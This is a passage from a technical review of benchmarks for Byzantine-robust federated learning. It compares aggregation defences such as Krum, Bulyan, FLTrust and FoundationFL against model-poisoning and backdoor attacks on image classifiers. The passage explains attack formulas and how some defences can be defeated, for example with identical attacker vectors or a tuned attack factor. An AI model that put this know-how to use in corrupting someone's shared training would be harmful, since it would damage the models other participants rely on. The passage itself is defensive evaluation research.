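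The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so at the same $\lambda$ it is about 13 times longer, relative to an update, in a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters than in a LeNet-5 with 60,000.

### Plain averaging beats Krum on MNIST

The table below shows final accuracy under model poisoning, averaged over both training algorithms and both data splits. It leaves out four defences, most of them aimed at backdoor attacks.

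| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| RFA (geometric median) | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
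| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% |

(Bucketing, which averages updates in small groups before applying Krum, probably did so badly because attackers ended up in most of the groups.)

These averages are slightly too high. They match the published averages for each attack only if they include the runs without an attack. Excluding those runs would lower the plain mean's average on MNIST from 62.4% to about 58% and Bulyan's from 56.4% to about 52%, but would hardly change the ranking.

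On MNIST, six robust rules did worse than no defence at all. One cause is the 48% corruption fraction in the FedSGD runs. Krum requires $2f+2<n$, which just fails with 24 attackers among 50 clients because both sides equal 50. Krum sums each update's squared distances to its 24 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. If the attackers all send the same vector, each has 23 neighbours at distance zero, so only one honest neighbour adds to its score. In the units used earlier, where two honest updates are 2 apart in squared distance, an honest update scores about 48. Krum therefore selects an attacker's update as long as its squared distance to an honest update is less than 48, which allows a shift of almost 7σ in every coordinate. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, the limit was 1.4σ.

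Bulyan fell further short of the number of clients it requires, which is at least 99 to withstand 24 attackers. The standard formula would leave it no updates to average, so the FedSGD runs must have used a modified version or assumed fewer attackers.

Something similar seems to have happened to the trimmed mean. If the server cuts 24 values from each end of 50, two are left, and their average is the median. The two rules should then have given identical results, but on IID MNIST with FedSGD the median averaged 91.9% and the trimmed mean 72.6%. The server evidently trimmed fewer values than there were attackers. On IID MNIST with FedOpt, the trimmed mean and the plain mean both averaged 75.1%. Chen and colleagues later showed that the trimmed mean fails quickly when the server assumes too few attackers, so its low place in this table mostly reflects how it was set up.

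In the FedOpt runs, 4 of the 20 clients are attackers, which is within the limits of both Krum and Bulyan. Yet on IID MNIST Krum averaged 72.0% and Bulyan 65.3%, again below the plain mean. The likely cause here is the type of attack. IPM at $\varepsilon=0.5$, for example, only slows plain averaging down. But if Krum selects the attackers' vector, as it tends to late in training, the aggregate is −0.5 times the honest mean and the model moves backwards. A rule that selects updates can give full weight to a vector that would have a fifth of the weight in an average.

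The average also hides what happened in each run. Suppose a rule reaches 98% in seven of nine runs and collapses to 10% in the other two. It averages 78%. With a third collapse it averages 69%. Krum's 72% and the plain mean's 75% could therefore come from two or three failures each, against different attacks, and an operator who expected a model with 72% accuracy would probably get one that works well or one that doesn't work at all. (Worst-case scoring avoids this.)

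On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the plain mean ranked below every classic rule. Attacks designed to resemble honest updates did little damage there, while noise and sign flipping, which Krum is good at rejecting, did a lot.

### Do crude attacks really do the most damage?

Zhang and colleagues name Gaussian noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack as the most effective of the eight attacks. This seems to weaken Khan and colleagues' claim that relying on simple attacks is a pitfall.

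Whether the claim holds depends on how one averages the results. The next table gives the average accuracy over all defences, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published figures. Without an attack, the averages are 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IID, both datasets | Non-IID, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
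| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% | 65.5% | 46.0% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% | 57.2% | 59.6% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 52.1% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 43.1% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 46.1% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% | 82.1% | 77.1% |

Gaussian noise is the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and on IID data. On MNIST and on non-IID data, it is the weakest apart from Mimic. Min-Sum is the strongest on non-IID data. *SoK* says in one passage that the two simple attacks are most effective on more heterogeneous data, and in another that they are most effective on IID data. The results for Gaussian noise support the second claim.

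ALIE has almost no effect on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low attack strength that its formula gives, but that explanation fits only the FedOpt runs, where the formula gives 0.16σ. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, it gives 1.4σ.

The paper offers two explanations for the success of Gaussian noise. The one that fits better is that many defences have no protection against very large updates. The other is that honest updates become roughly Gaussian as training converges, which makes the noise harder to detect. This can't be the main reason. Zero-mean noise the size of an honest update would do little harm even if undetected, because fresh draws cancel over clients and rounds. Serious damage needs noise much larger than the honest updates.

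A hypothetical example shows how this drives the average. Without an attack, 18 rules all reach 75% accuracy. A crude attack reduces 8 of them to 10% and has no effect on the other 10, so the average is 46%. A subtle attack lowers all 18 to 60%, so it looks much weaker on average. Yet anyone using one of the 10 rules that withstand the crude attack loses 15 points only under the subtle one.

The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated project page that reruns FLPoison's attacks on MNIST, gives a real example of this. Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 9.8%, while Krum kept 90.9%, Multi-Krum 93.8% and Bulyan 95.7%. The page ranks Bulyan first by worst-case accuracy, although it is second from last in FLPoison's MNIST averages. A smaller share of attackers would explain the difference. The page is one developer's project and weak evidence, but its Gaussian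 noise result is what one would expect from the rules' definitions.

A benchmark should include noise and sign flipping because a surprising number of published defences fail against them, but passing these tests is only the minimum. If a new rule has a built-in length limit, testing it against Gaussian noise shows almost nothing, however much the noise damages other rules.

FLPoison also omits PoisonedFL, a harder attack than the sophisticated ones it includes. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), who introduced PoisonedFL in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that existing attacks coordinate malicious clients only within a round, so their effects partly cancel from one round to the next. PoisonedFL keeps the malicious updates consistent over many rounds, and they report that it breaks eight defences.

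The Fang attack deserves its high rank in all but one column. But FLPoison uses the version built against Krum, so the attack is not adapted to the other 16 defences. Krum does poorly partly because it is the only rule whose selection step an attack was designed to exploit.

### A different order for backdoors

A successful backdoor has little effect on how the model classifies ordinary inputs, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. For the seven attacks with poisoned data, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the attack success rate, which a good defence keeps low. This rate is the share of poisoned test examples that the model classifies as the attacker intended.

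| Rule | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 94.2% | 71.3% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 95.3% | 67.8% |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | 11.3% | 87.5% | 65.3% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 92.7% | 68.0% |
| Median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| DnC | 53.2% | 17.6% | 86.9% | 69.5% |
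| RFA | 62.5% | 51.7% | 94.8% | 75.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| Centered clipping | 74.1% | 59.8% | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% | 91.5% | 70.8% |
| Plain mean | 76.7% | 57.9% | 89.6% | 64.2% |

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan are near the bottom of the MNIST table for model poisoning but near the top here, probably because the attackers send different kinds of updates. In IPM or Min-Max, they all send the same carefully placed vector, and the copies improve one another's scores because Krum favours updates that are close to others. Backdoor clients mostly train on their own poisoned data, so their updates differ from one another as well as from the honest ones. Some backdoor attacks also scale up the malicious update, which makes it even easier for Krum to reject.

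Rules that keep some contribution from every client do much worse against backdoors. Backdoors succeed about as often under the trimmed mean, centered clipping and norm clipping as under plain averaging. A backdoor needs only a modest change to the model, and honest clients' updates don't counteract it because their data has no examples with the trigger. Clipping shrinks the malicious updates, but that may not matter over hundreds of rounds. CRFL, a clipping defence with a proven certified bound against backdoors, also did no better than the plain mean, with success rates of 76.0% and 63.4%.

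FLTrust's clean data helped much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The attacker also trains on ordinary images, so a backdoored update mostly points in the right direction and can get a good trust score.

Low attack success rates came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RFA reached 75.5% accuracy and Krum 61.8%. To rank the rules on one scale, Zhang and colleagues divide each rule's accuracy under attack by its accuracy without an attack, then add one minus the attack success rate. A perfect defence would score 2, and only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. The score treats losing a point of relative accuracy as equal to gaining a point of attack success, which few operators would accept in an application such as a face-recognition lock.

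Simple attacks also did well here. The most successful was BadNets, which stamps a fixed pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels. Its success rate was 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. The attackers poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64. AlterMin, which alternates between training the backdoor and making the update look normal, reached 43.0% and 5.1%. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 49.4%, so it accidentally worked as an untargeted attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to settings that need adjusting for each dataset, so AlterMin may be stronger if tuned.

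### Was it a fair contest?

FLTrust was the only defence given clean data on the server. That data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for the method. A company might be able to collect such a sample, but a group of hospitals that can't share patient records might not.

The clean data helped FLTrust beat DnC only on the non-IID splits. On IID data, FLTrust averaged 84.2% over the four combinations of dataset and algorithm, while DnC, the best rule without clean data, averaged 86.1%. On non-IID data, FLTrust averaged 79.8% and DnC 67.1%. This makes sense, because a trusted reference helps the server tell unusual honest clients from malicious ones.

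The comparison still lacks two controls. The first is a model trained only on the server's clean data, which would show how much the clients contributed. The second would let the other rules use the same data, for example by choosing the number of attackers that Krum or the trimmed mean assumes according to accuracy on the clean set. Without these controls, FLTrust's lead shows that clean data is useful, but not whether FLTrust is the best way to use it.

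The other problem is that Zhang and colleagues describe no search for the best settings on each dataset. They kept as close as they could to the values in the original papers, but lowered the learning rate for some defences that converged slowly on non-IID data. This is the published-defaults protocol with exceptions. It suits DnC, whose success Zhang and colleagues credit partly to its having no settings that depend on the dataset or algorithm.

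Two defences lack some or all of their CIFAR-10 results. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. On non-IID MNIST with FedSGD it averaged 81.1% under model poisoning, second only to FLTrust, but on CIFAR-10 it stopped with errors in every setting. DeepSight, which inspects the network's outputs for signs of poisoned training data, has no result for one of the four CIFAR-10 settings under model poisoning, and none for CIFAR-10 under data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the defences' own settings, which do not adapt to the dataset. DeepSight's CIFAR-10 average of 52.9% under model poisoning therefore covers three settings, while the other rules' averages cover four. Those three include the hard combination of FedSGD and non-IID data, where DeepSight averaged 23.6%.

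A crash is useful information for an engineer choosing a library, but poor evidence about the method, because an hour of adjustment might fix it.

### Running time and the share of attackers

Zhang and colleagues timed every defence on IID MNIST with FedSGD over 300 rounds. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, RFA and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Auror, an early method that clusters the values in each coordinate, took 194 times as long. DnC took 735 times as long, FoolsGold 1,634 times, and DeepSight 1.71 million times. Clipping added little time, and FLTrust and FLAME were among the faster of the effective defences.

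Even a large ratio can mean a short delay, because averaging 50 small vectors takes almost no time. If averaging took a tenth of a millisecond, DnC would take 74 milliseconds per round, which is too little to matter, but DeepSight would take nearly three minutes, which would rule it out for most uses. DeepSight is slow because it tests each model on up to 20,000 random inputs. DnC's ratio should also fall for larger networks, since its slow step uses a random subset of the coordinates, and that subset need not grow with the model.

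More sophisticated attacks also take more computation. The Fang attack made a round take 97 times as long as in normal training, mostly because it runs Krum repeatedly. That delay might expose an attacker using a phone, but one with a rented server could avoid it.

They also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST, testing 5, 10 and 24 out of 50. Going from 5 to 24 lowered average accuracy by 15% under Gaussian noise, 31% under the Fang attack and 35% under sign flipping. Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%.

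DnC's 1% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where it averaged 66.1% on non-IID MNIST with FedSGD and 24 attackers. The choice of attacks probably explains the difference. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used only the three attacks that did the most damage on average. This excluded Min-Max, Min-Sum and ALIE, which did the most damage in the non-IID MNIST setting but were weak on average elsewhere.

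Under data poisoning, increasing the share of attackers left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the attack success rate by 4% to 37%, depending on the attack. The defences also ranked differently. DnC and FLTrust, whose performance had barely changed under model poisoning, deteriorated most, while FLAME kept the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success rate.

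## Scoring by the worst attack: ByzFL

A rule can average 72% in FLPoison even if its models either work well or fail completely. González and colleagues, who released the ByzFL library in May 2025, instead score each rule by its accuracy under the attack that hurts it most. For two of the attacks, the library also searches for the most damaging strength.

### What the library contains

González and colleagues list ten robust rules. Five are familiar from earlier benchmarks: Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and centered clipping. The other five are:

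- mean around median, which averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate
- minimum diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together
- smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates whose spread in their most variable direction is smallest
- MoNNA, which averages the updates nearest to a trusted one
- the covariance-bound agnostic filter, which reduces the weight of updates that stand out along the direction of greatest variance

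Some of these are practical only with few clients. Minimum diameter averaging, for example, by definition compares every possible group of $n-f$ updates, which means 15,504 groups for 5 attackers among 20 clients, but about 120 trillion for FLPoison's 24 among 50. The list doesn't include FLTrust, DnC or FLAME, the three defences that stood out in FLPoison.

Users can add four pre-aggregation steps: bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing, clipping to a fixed maximum length, and adaptive robust clipping (ARC), which sets the maximum length from the updates. They can train with FedSGD or FedAvg, which González and colleagues chose because both have robust versions with proven guarantees.

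The data split among clients can be IID, Dirichlet or gamma similarity. Under gamma similarity, ByzFL distributes a share $\gamma$ of the examples at random and the rest in order of label. The split is IID when $\gamma=1$, and when $\gamma=0$, with ten clients and ten digits, nearly all of each client's examples are of one digit.

One function call runs every combination in the configuration file and stores the results for plotting. Users can also apply the rules and attacks to ordinary vectors without training a model, which makes it easy to check small examples by hand.

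### Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM

ALIE and IPM each fix a direction and leave the length open. Let $\lambda$ be the attack factor, $\bar g$ the honest mean, and $s$ the vector of standard deviations of the honest updates in each coordinate. The malicious vector is

$$b(\lambda) = \bar g + \lambda s \ \ \text{(ALIE)}, \qquad b(\lambda) = -\lambda\,\bar g \ \ \text{(IPM)}$$

The *Byzantine Client* page of ByzFL's documentation applies IPM with a factor of 3 to the three honest updates from the earlier four-client example, so each attacker sends (−12, −15, −18).

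Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM choose the factor again whenever they receive a new set of honest updates. The simulated attacker reads those updates and computes the malicious vector for each factor in a preset grid. It adds $f$ copies of the vector to the honest updates and runs the server's aggregation rule on the full set, including any pre-aggregation steps. It then measures how far the output lies from the honest mean and keeps the factor that gives the greatest distance:

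$$\lambda_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\ \bigl\lVert \bar g - \mathrm{AGG}(x_1,\dots,x_{n-f},\,b(\lambda),\dots,b(\lambda)) \bigr\rVert$$

These are adaptive attacks by an attacker who knows the rule and sees every honest update. They add computing time because each candidate factor requires another run of the aggregation rule. With 20 candidates, the program aggregates 21 times per round instead of once.

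The table shows what Opt-ALIE would find in the earlier example of 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, in a large model with independent coordinates. Each value is the per-coordinate distance between the aggregation rule's output and the honest mean, calculated with the honest updates at their expected positions.

| Rule | Factor 0.25 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.06σ | 0.13σ | 0.25σ | 0.50σ |
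| Trimmed mean | 0.13σ | 0.25σ | 0.42σ | 0.52σ |
| Median | 0.25σ | 0.42σ | 0.43σ | 0.43σ |
| Krum | 0.25σ | 0.50σ | 1.00σ | 0.97σ |

The standard ALIE formula gives a factor of 0.25 here. The search selects a factor of 2 against the trimmed mean but 1 against Krum, because Krum rejects the malicious vectors when the factor is 2.

### Why the greatest distance may not do the most harm

Krum's last entry in the table shows a flaw in the search. At a factor of 2, Krum selects an honest client's update, which lies about 0.97σ from the honest mean because of ordinary noise. If the grid contained only 0.25, 0.5 and 2, Opt-ALIE would choose 2, and the attack would have no effect.

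Over 100 rounds of equal step size, independent errors of 0.97σ add up to about 10σ per coordinate, while a shift of 0.5σ in the same direction every round adds up to 50σ. The search would therefore select the factor that gives the greater distance in one round, even though it has only a fifth of the effect over 100 rounds.

Distance from the honest mean also doesn't measure direction, an objection Xie and colleagues raised to the early theorems. If the server outputs 2.5 times the honest mean, the error is 1.5 times the mean's length, yet the step still points downhill. An output of −0.2 times the mean has a smaller error, 1.2 times the mean's length, but moves the model uphill. The longer step can also do harm by overshooting, but at a low learning rate it may speed up training.

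A third problem is that Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM optimize each round separately, so they miss the attacks across rounds that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed. An attacker planning ahead might accept a smaller shift now to keep the same direction later, or to mislead a rule such as centered clipping that starts from the previous round's result.

These limitations don't make the search worse than the usual defaults, as long as the grid is fine enough and the experimenter also runs the fixed versions. But "optimal" in these names means only that the search optimizes one quantity, along one direction, for a single round.

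### The best round under the worst attack

For each number of Byzantine clients and each data split, ByzFL takes the rule's best test accuracy during training under each listed attack and reports the lowest. With $\mathrm{acc}_{a,t}$ for the accuracy in round $t$ under attack $a$:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \min_{a}\ \max_{t}\ \mathrm{acc}_{a,t}$$

González and colleagues argue that scoring by the worst attack makes comparisons fairer, because a rule often does well against the attack it was designed for and badly against others. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) has the same aim. It assumes the server knows little about how many attackers there are or what methods they use, and proposes a defence that switches between aggregation rules to avoid the worst failures.

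Taking the minimum over attacks suits this aim, but taking the maximum over rounds works against it. The example run in ByzFL's package description shows how much taking the maximum can matter. It has three honest clients and one IPM attacker, and the server uses the trimmed mean after clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing. Accuracy on MNIST was 93.2% after 300 steps, 85.9% after 400, 95.4% after 500 and 91.9% after 600. If the run had stopped at step 400, its highest accuracy would have been 7.3 points above its final accuracy. At step 1,000 the gap was half a point.

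A server can identify the best round and keep its model only if it has clean, labelled data of the kind FLTrust needs. ByzFL therefore scores every rule as if the server had such data for choosing the round, although the rules themselves aggregate without it.

The maximum also rises with the number of measurements when accuracy fluctuates. A study that tests the model every 10 rounds will tend to report higher scores than one that tests it every 50 rounds, even with the same rule and attack. Reporting the final accuracy, or the average over the last few measurements, would remove most of this advantage.

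### How the library selects settings

*Framework for Byzantine ML*, the documentation for an early release of ByzFL (version 0.0.2), gives the clearest account of tuning. The user sets aside part of the training data for validation and lists several values for settings such as the learning rate or momentum. After the runs finish, the script evaluate_results.py chooses "the best hyperparameters" and draws the heatmaps.

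That description leaves open whether the script tunes separately for each attack or once for the worst one. This choice determined which of the invented rules P and Q ranked higher in the earlier example, so anyone publishing ByzFL results should state which method they used. The sample file in the 2025 paper has only one learning rate and one momentum value, so an experiment that follows it involves no tuning.

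The early release also lets users set the true number of Byzantine clients separately from the number the server guards against, so they can repeat the kind of test in which Chen and colleagues found large losses from a wrong estimate. Training and data splitting have separate random seeds. On very uneven data, a rule may do well only because one split was favourable, and repeating the training on that split would not reveal this.

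### The trimmed-mean heatmap

The published demonstration tests one rule, the trimmed mean after clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, with 10 honest clients and FedSGD. Its heatmap shows the worst-case accuracy for each combination of $\gamma$ and number of Byzantine clients, so readers can see where the rule fails as attackers increase or the clients' data become less similar.

Another plot tracks training in one hard case, with 2 Byzantine clients and $\gamma=0$. The trimmed mean did well under Opt-ALIE but poorly under the other two attacks. An experimenter who used only Opt-ALIE would have called the rule robust, even though a search had set the attack's strength. The heatmap prevents that mistake but doesn't show which attack produced each value, which an engineer would need to know to fix the weakness.

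The plot also suggests that optimising the distance in one round doesn't guarantee a damaging attack, but the attacks differ in direction as well as length, so this isn't a clean test.

González and colleagues publish no comparison between rules, so their paper supplies a way to test rules and no ranking of them.

### Seven rules scored two ways

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each attack separately, so readers can score the same runs by average or by worst case. It compares seven rules, including its own, TQ. Under TQ, the server starts from an estimate of the centre and ignores updates farther from it than a threshold, whereas centered clipping would shorten them.

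One of ByzFL's MNIST tests has 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine. The experimenters sort 60% of the data by label ($\rho=0.6$ in the paper's notation) before dividing it among the clients, and distribute the rest at random. The six attacks are Gaussian noise, ALIE, bit flipping (here, reversing the sign of the update), IPM, label flipping and Mimic.

The averages and minima below are calculated from the published accuracies. The last column leaves out bit flipping.

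| Rule | Average over six attacks | Worst case | Worst case without bit flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQ | 95.0% | 92.5% (ALIE) | 92.5% (ALIE) |
| Median | 82.8% | 52.8% (IPM) | 52.8% (IPM) |
| Trimmed mean | 79.8% | 33.6% (bit flipping) | 75.0% (IPM) |
| RFA (geometric median) | 79.5% | 9.2% (bit flipping) | 90.7% (ALIE) |
| MCA | 79.3% | 12.2% (bit flipping) | 82.6% (IPM) |
| Huber | 78.8% | 9.8% (bit flipping) | 81.1% (IPM) |
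| Krum | 76.0% | 10.4% (bit flipping) | 71.3% (Mimic) |

(MCA gives distant updates smoothly decreasing weights. Wang and colleagues show that Huber is equivalent to centered clipping.)

RFA beats Krum by 3.4 points on average but falls 1.3 points behind it in the worst case. Their worst-case accuracies, 9.2% for RFA and 10.4% for Krum, are both about what guessing among ten digits would achieve, so both rules failed completely and the difference is not a reason to choose Krum. A worst-case score is useful for separating rules that fail from rules that don't, but not very useful for ranking the ones that fail.

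The trimmed mean and RFA have averages within half a point of each other, but RFA kept at least 90% under five attacks and collapsed under one, reversed gradients, while the trimmed mean had two weak results, at 75.0% and 33.6%. An operator who could rule out reversed gradients would prefer RFA, but otherwise neither rule would be useful.

A worst-case score also depends on whether runs are averaged before the minimum is taken. The median's 52.8% under IPM is a mean over repeated runs with a standard deviation of 33.7 points, so some runs probably went well and at least one went very badly. Using the worst run would lower the median's score considerably. A worst-case score should come with the spread between seeds or a statement that it is a minimum of averages.

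The minima also need recalculating, because six of the 56 worst-case values that Wang and colleagues print are not the lowest in their rows. On CIFAR-10 with 4 Byzantine clients among 25, they list the trimmed mean's worst case as 61.97%, though it reached only 46.76% under IPM. Correcting this moves the trimmed mean from second place to fourth. With all six values corrected, TQ stays first in every setting.

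### The minimum depends on the list of attacks

Removing one attack from the MNIST test changes nearly the whole ranking below first place. RFA rises from last to second, and the median drops from second to last. Both rankings are correct for the attacks they include. But a rule's worst score over six attacks is an upper limit on the accuracy it would keep against the best possible attacker, not a guaranteed minimum, because testing more attacks can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

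This also affects the winner, TQ, whose inventors entered it and chose the attacks. They deliberately made IPM strong, with vectors longer than honest ones. With 6 attackers among 20 clients, the intended factor is presumably 7. (The printed formula points the vector in the helpful direction, probably because of a sign error.) A rule that ignores distant updates should easily reject such vectors. The test omits IPM at a small factor, the version that defeated Krum in 2019, because plain averaging can handle it.

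ALIE, an attack that stays close to the honest updates, hurt TQ most in all five MNIST settings in the main paper. Under ALIE at $\rho=0.6$, Huber and MCA both did better than TQ. An attacker inside TQ's threshold keeps its full influence, so a harder test would be to search for the strongest ALIE or IPM vector that the threshold lets through. Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM do roughly that, but Wang and colleagues don't describe such a search. TQ's 92.5% is impressive against this suite, but it could fall against an attack found by searching.

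ByzFL's standard Byzantine client cannot simulate some attacks. In ByzFL's source code, each attack produces one vector, and all $f$ attackers send copies of it. This makes the test harder for Krum, which favours clusters, and may make it easier for other rules. Wang and colleagues also tried mixed attacks on CIFAR-10, first with six attackers among 25 clients, each using a different method, and then with twelve attackers, two per method. TQ again did best. A user could build such a mixture in ByzFL by combining several Byzantine clients in a custom training loop.

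In principle, a proof could replace the list of attacks, because it covers every vector an attacker might send. In the usual guarantee, which Chen and colleagues used, a smaller $\kappa$ means a smaller possible error. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) narrows the possible values of $\kappa$ for Krum and Multi-Krum. For 6 attackers among 20 clients, its formulas put the best possible $\kappa$ between 1.8 and 10.2 for Krum, and between 3.0 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum when it averages $n-f$ updates. The ranges overlap, so the bounds don't establish which rule is more robust.

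The test results give another reason not to rank rules by such bounds. For the same numbers of clients and attackers, Wang and colleagues prove a $\kappa$ of about 14.4 for both TQ and Huber, but on MNIST one of these rules had a worst-case accuracy of 92.5% and the other 9.8%. $\kappa$ also measures distance in only a single round, a limitation it shares with the objective in Opt-ALIE.

### Four open libraries

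ByzFL, Blades and FLPoison overlap with FedSecurity, the attack and defence component of the FedML library. The table compares what each offers for testing a new rule.

| | ByzFL | Blades | FLPoison | FedSecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Sign and label flipping, ALIE, IPM, Opt-ALIE, Opt-IPM, Mimic | Noise, sign and label flipping, ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and others | 15, about half of them with poisoned data | Zero, random or reversed updates, label flipping, backdoors, data reconstruction |
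| Rules | 10, plus 4 pre-aggregation steps | 9 | 17 defences | Krum, RFA and others |
| Models in the examples or tests | Small convolutional network | Small convolutional network, ResNet | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 | Image networks, language models |
| Attack tuning | Fixed factor or grid search against the rule in use | User's settings; Min-Max has its own search | Mostly published formulas; some attacks have their own search | Strength is an optional setting |
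| Main measure | Worst-case accuracy, using the best round | Test accuracy over several seeds | Final accuracy and attack success rate | Test accuracy |
| Age and upkeep | Release 0.0.11; support status unclear in March 2026 | PyTorch 2.0 and Ray 2.8, both from 2023 | Published in February 2025 | Published in 2023 |

González and colleagues describe Blades as code for reproducing its own paper, not designed for others to extend. That seems too harsh, since Blades lets users add an attack with a short function. They also list FedML among the frameworks without built-in Byzantine attacks, overlooking FedSecurity. Their claim that ByzFL users can define an entire experiment without changing any code is stronger.

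Attacks with the same name can differ between libraries. FedSecurity's *backdoor_attack.py* implements a backdoor version of ALIE. Its comments list three steps: measure the spread of the corrupted clients' parameters, train a model with the backdoor, and keep the malicious parameters within a chosen number of standard deviations. According to the comments, the program does not implement the second step, so a defence could pass this "backdoor attack" without facing a trained backdoor.

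There is little evidence of how well any of the four is maintained. The catalogue entry for ByzFL at EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), edited in March 2026, lists support as "Inactive" at the centre and "Unknown" at the laboratory that wrote the code. C4DT's entry for Karimireddy and colleagues' software, *Byzantine Robust Optimizer*, has the same two labels, so they may reflect how the catalogue is kept more than the state of either project. The software versions listed in Blades' *Overview* are a more practical concern, because a researcher may need to recreate a 2023 environment before running the first test.

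## Old rules with added steps against new rules

In ByzFL's demonstration, the server clips and mixes the updates before it applies the trimmed mean, a rule from 2018. If such steps can repair an old rule, researchers may not need to keep inventing new ones. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that new rules are unnecessary. Minghong Fang, the first author, also led the 2020 paper whose attacks broke several of the older rules.

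### FoundationFL: copies of one client's update

Their method, FoundationFL, adds extra updates made by the server. The server first records the largest and smallest value in each coordinate, which gives two vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$. It then scores each client by the distance to the nearer of the two:

$$s_i = \min\{\lVert x_i - g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert x_i - g_{\min}\rVert\}$$

The server picks the update with the highest score, adds $m$ copies of it, and applies the median or the trimmed mean to all $n+m$ vectors. Usually $m$ is half the number of clients $n$. The paper describes a high score as a sign of malice, but this must be a slip, because the server copies the update with the highest score.

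With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, the server adds 10 copies of one chosen update. The attackers' share of the updates falls from 25% to 17% if the chosen update is honest, but rises to 50% if it comes from an attacker.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 12 attacks and compared it with ten other rules. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives the lowest accuracy over six untargeted attacks, calculated from the published error rates. HAR contains phone sensor readings of people's activities. The CelebA task is to classify whether a face is smiling, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. GAS is a 2023 method that splits each update into parts, applies an old rule to each part, and drops the clients that deviate most.

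| Dataset | Plain mean, no attack | Trimmed mean | GAS + trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL + trimmed mean | FoundationFL + median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 73% | 71% | 77% | 95% | 93% |
| Fashion MNIST | 82% | 53% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 79% |
| HAR | 95% | 74% | 65% | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| Purchase | 83% | 53% | 21% | 51% | 78% | 76% |
| CelebA | 77% | 44% | 47% | 53% | 75% | 74% |
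| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 21% | 10% | 16% | 75% | 75% |

The gains are large and consistent, and they extend to backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that scales up backdoored updates succeeded 96% of the time against the trimmed mean alone and 2% with FoundationFL added. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 88% or higher with 45% of clients malicious.

Extra vectors alone don't help. In a control experiment, the server added random vectors with the same mean and spread as the received updates. Under the 2020 attack on the trimmed mean, that rule's accuracy on MNIST was then 9%, compared with 73% with nothing added. The attackers' values had distorted the mean and spread that the server used to draw the vectors.

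The evidence against new rules is more limited. Apart from GAS, the comparison includes only two newer rules, FoolsGold and FLAME, and omits FLTrust, DnC and centered clipping. FoolsGold and FLAME were tested only on MNIST, where FLAME's lowest accuracy under an untargeted attack was still 83%. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST tests also used the grouped data split that Khan and colleagues found much easier to defend than a Dirichlet split. In a harder MNIST test, with only four digits per client, FoundationFL's accuracy stayed between 89% and 94% under the untargeted attacks.

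### Two clients that could defeat the selection step

An attacker can influence which update the server copies. When Fang and colleagues had the server use only the selected update, accuracy fell to 9% under two of the attacks, so the server sometimes selects a malicious update.

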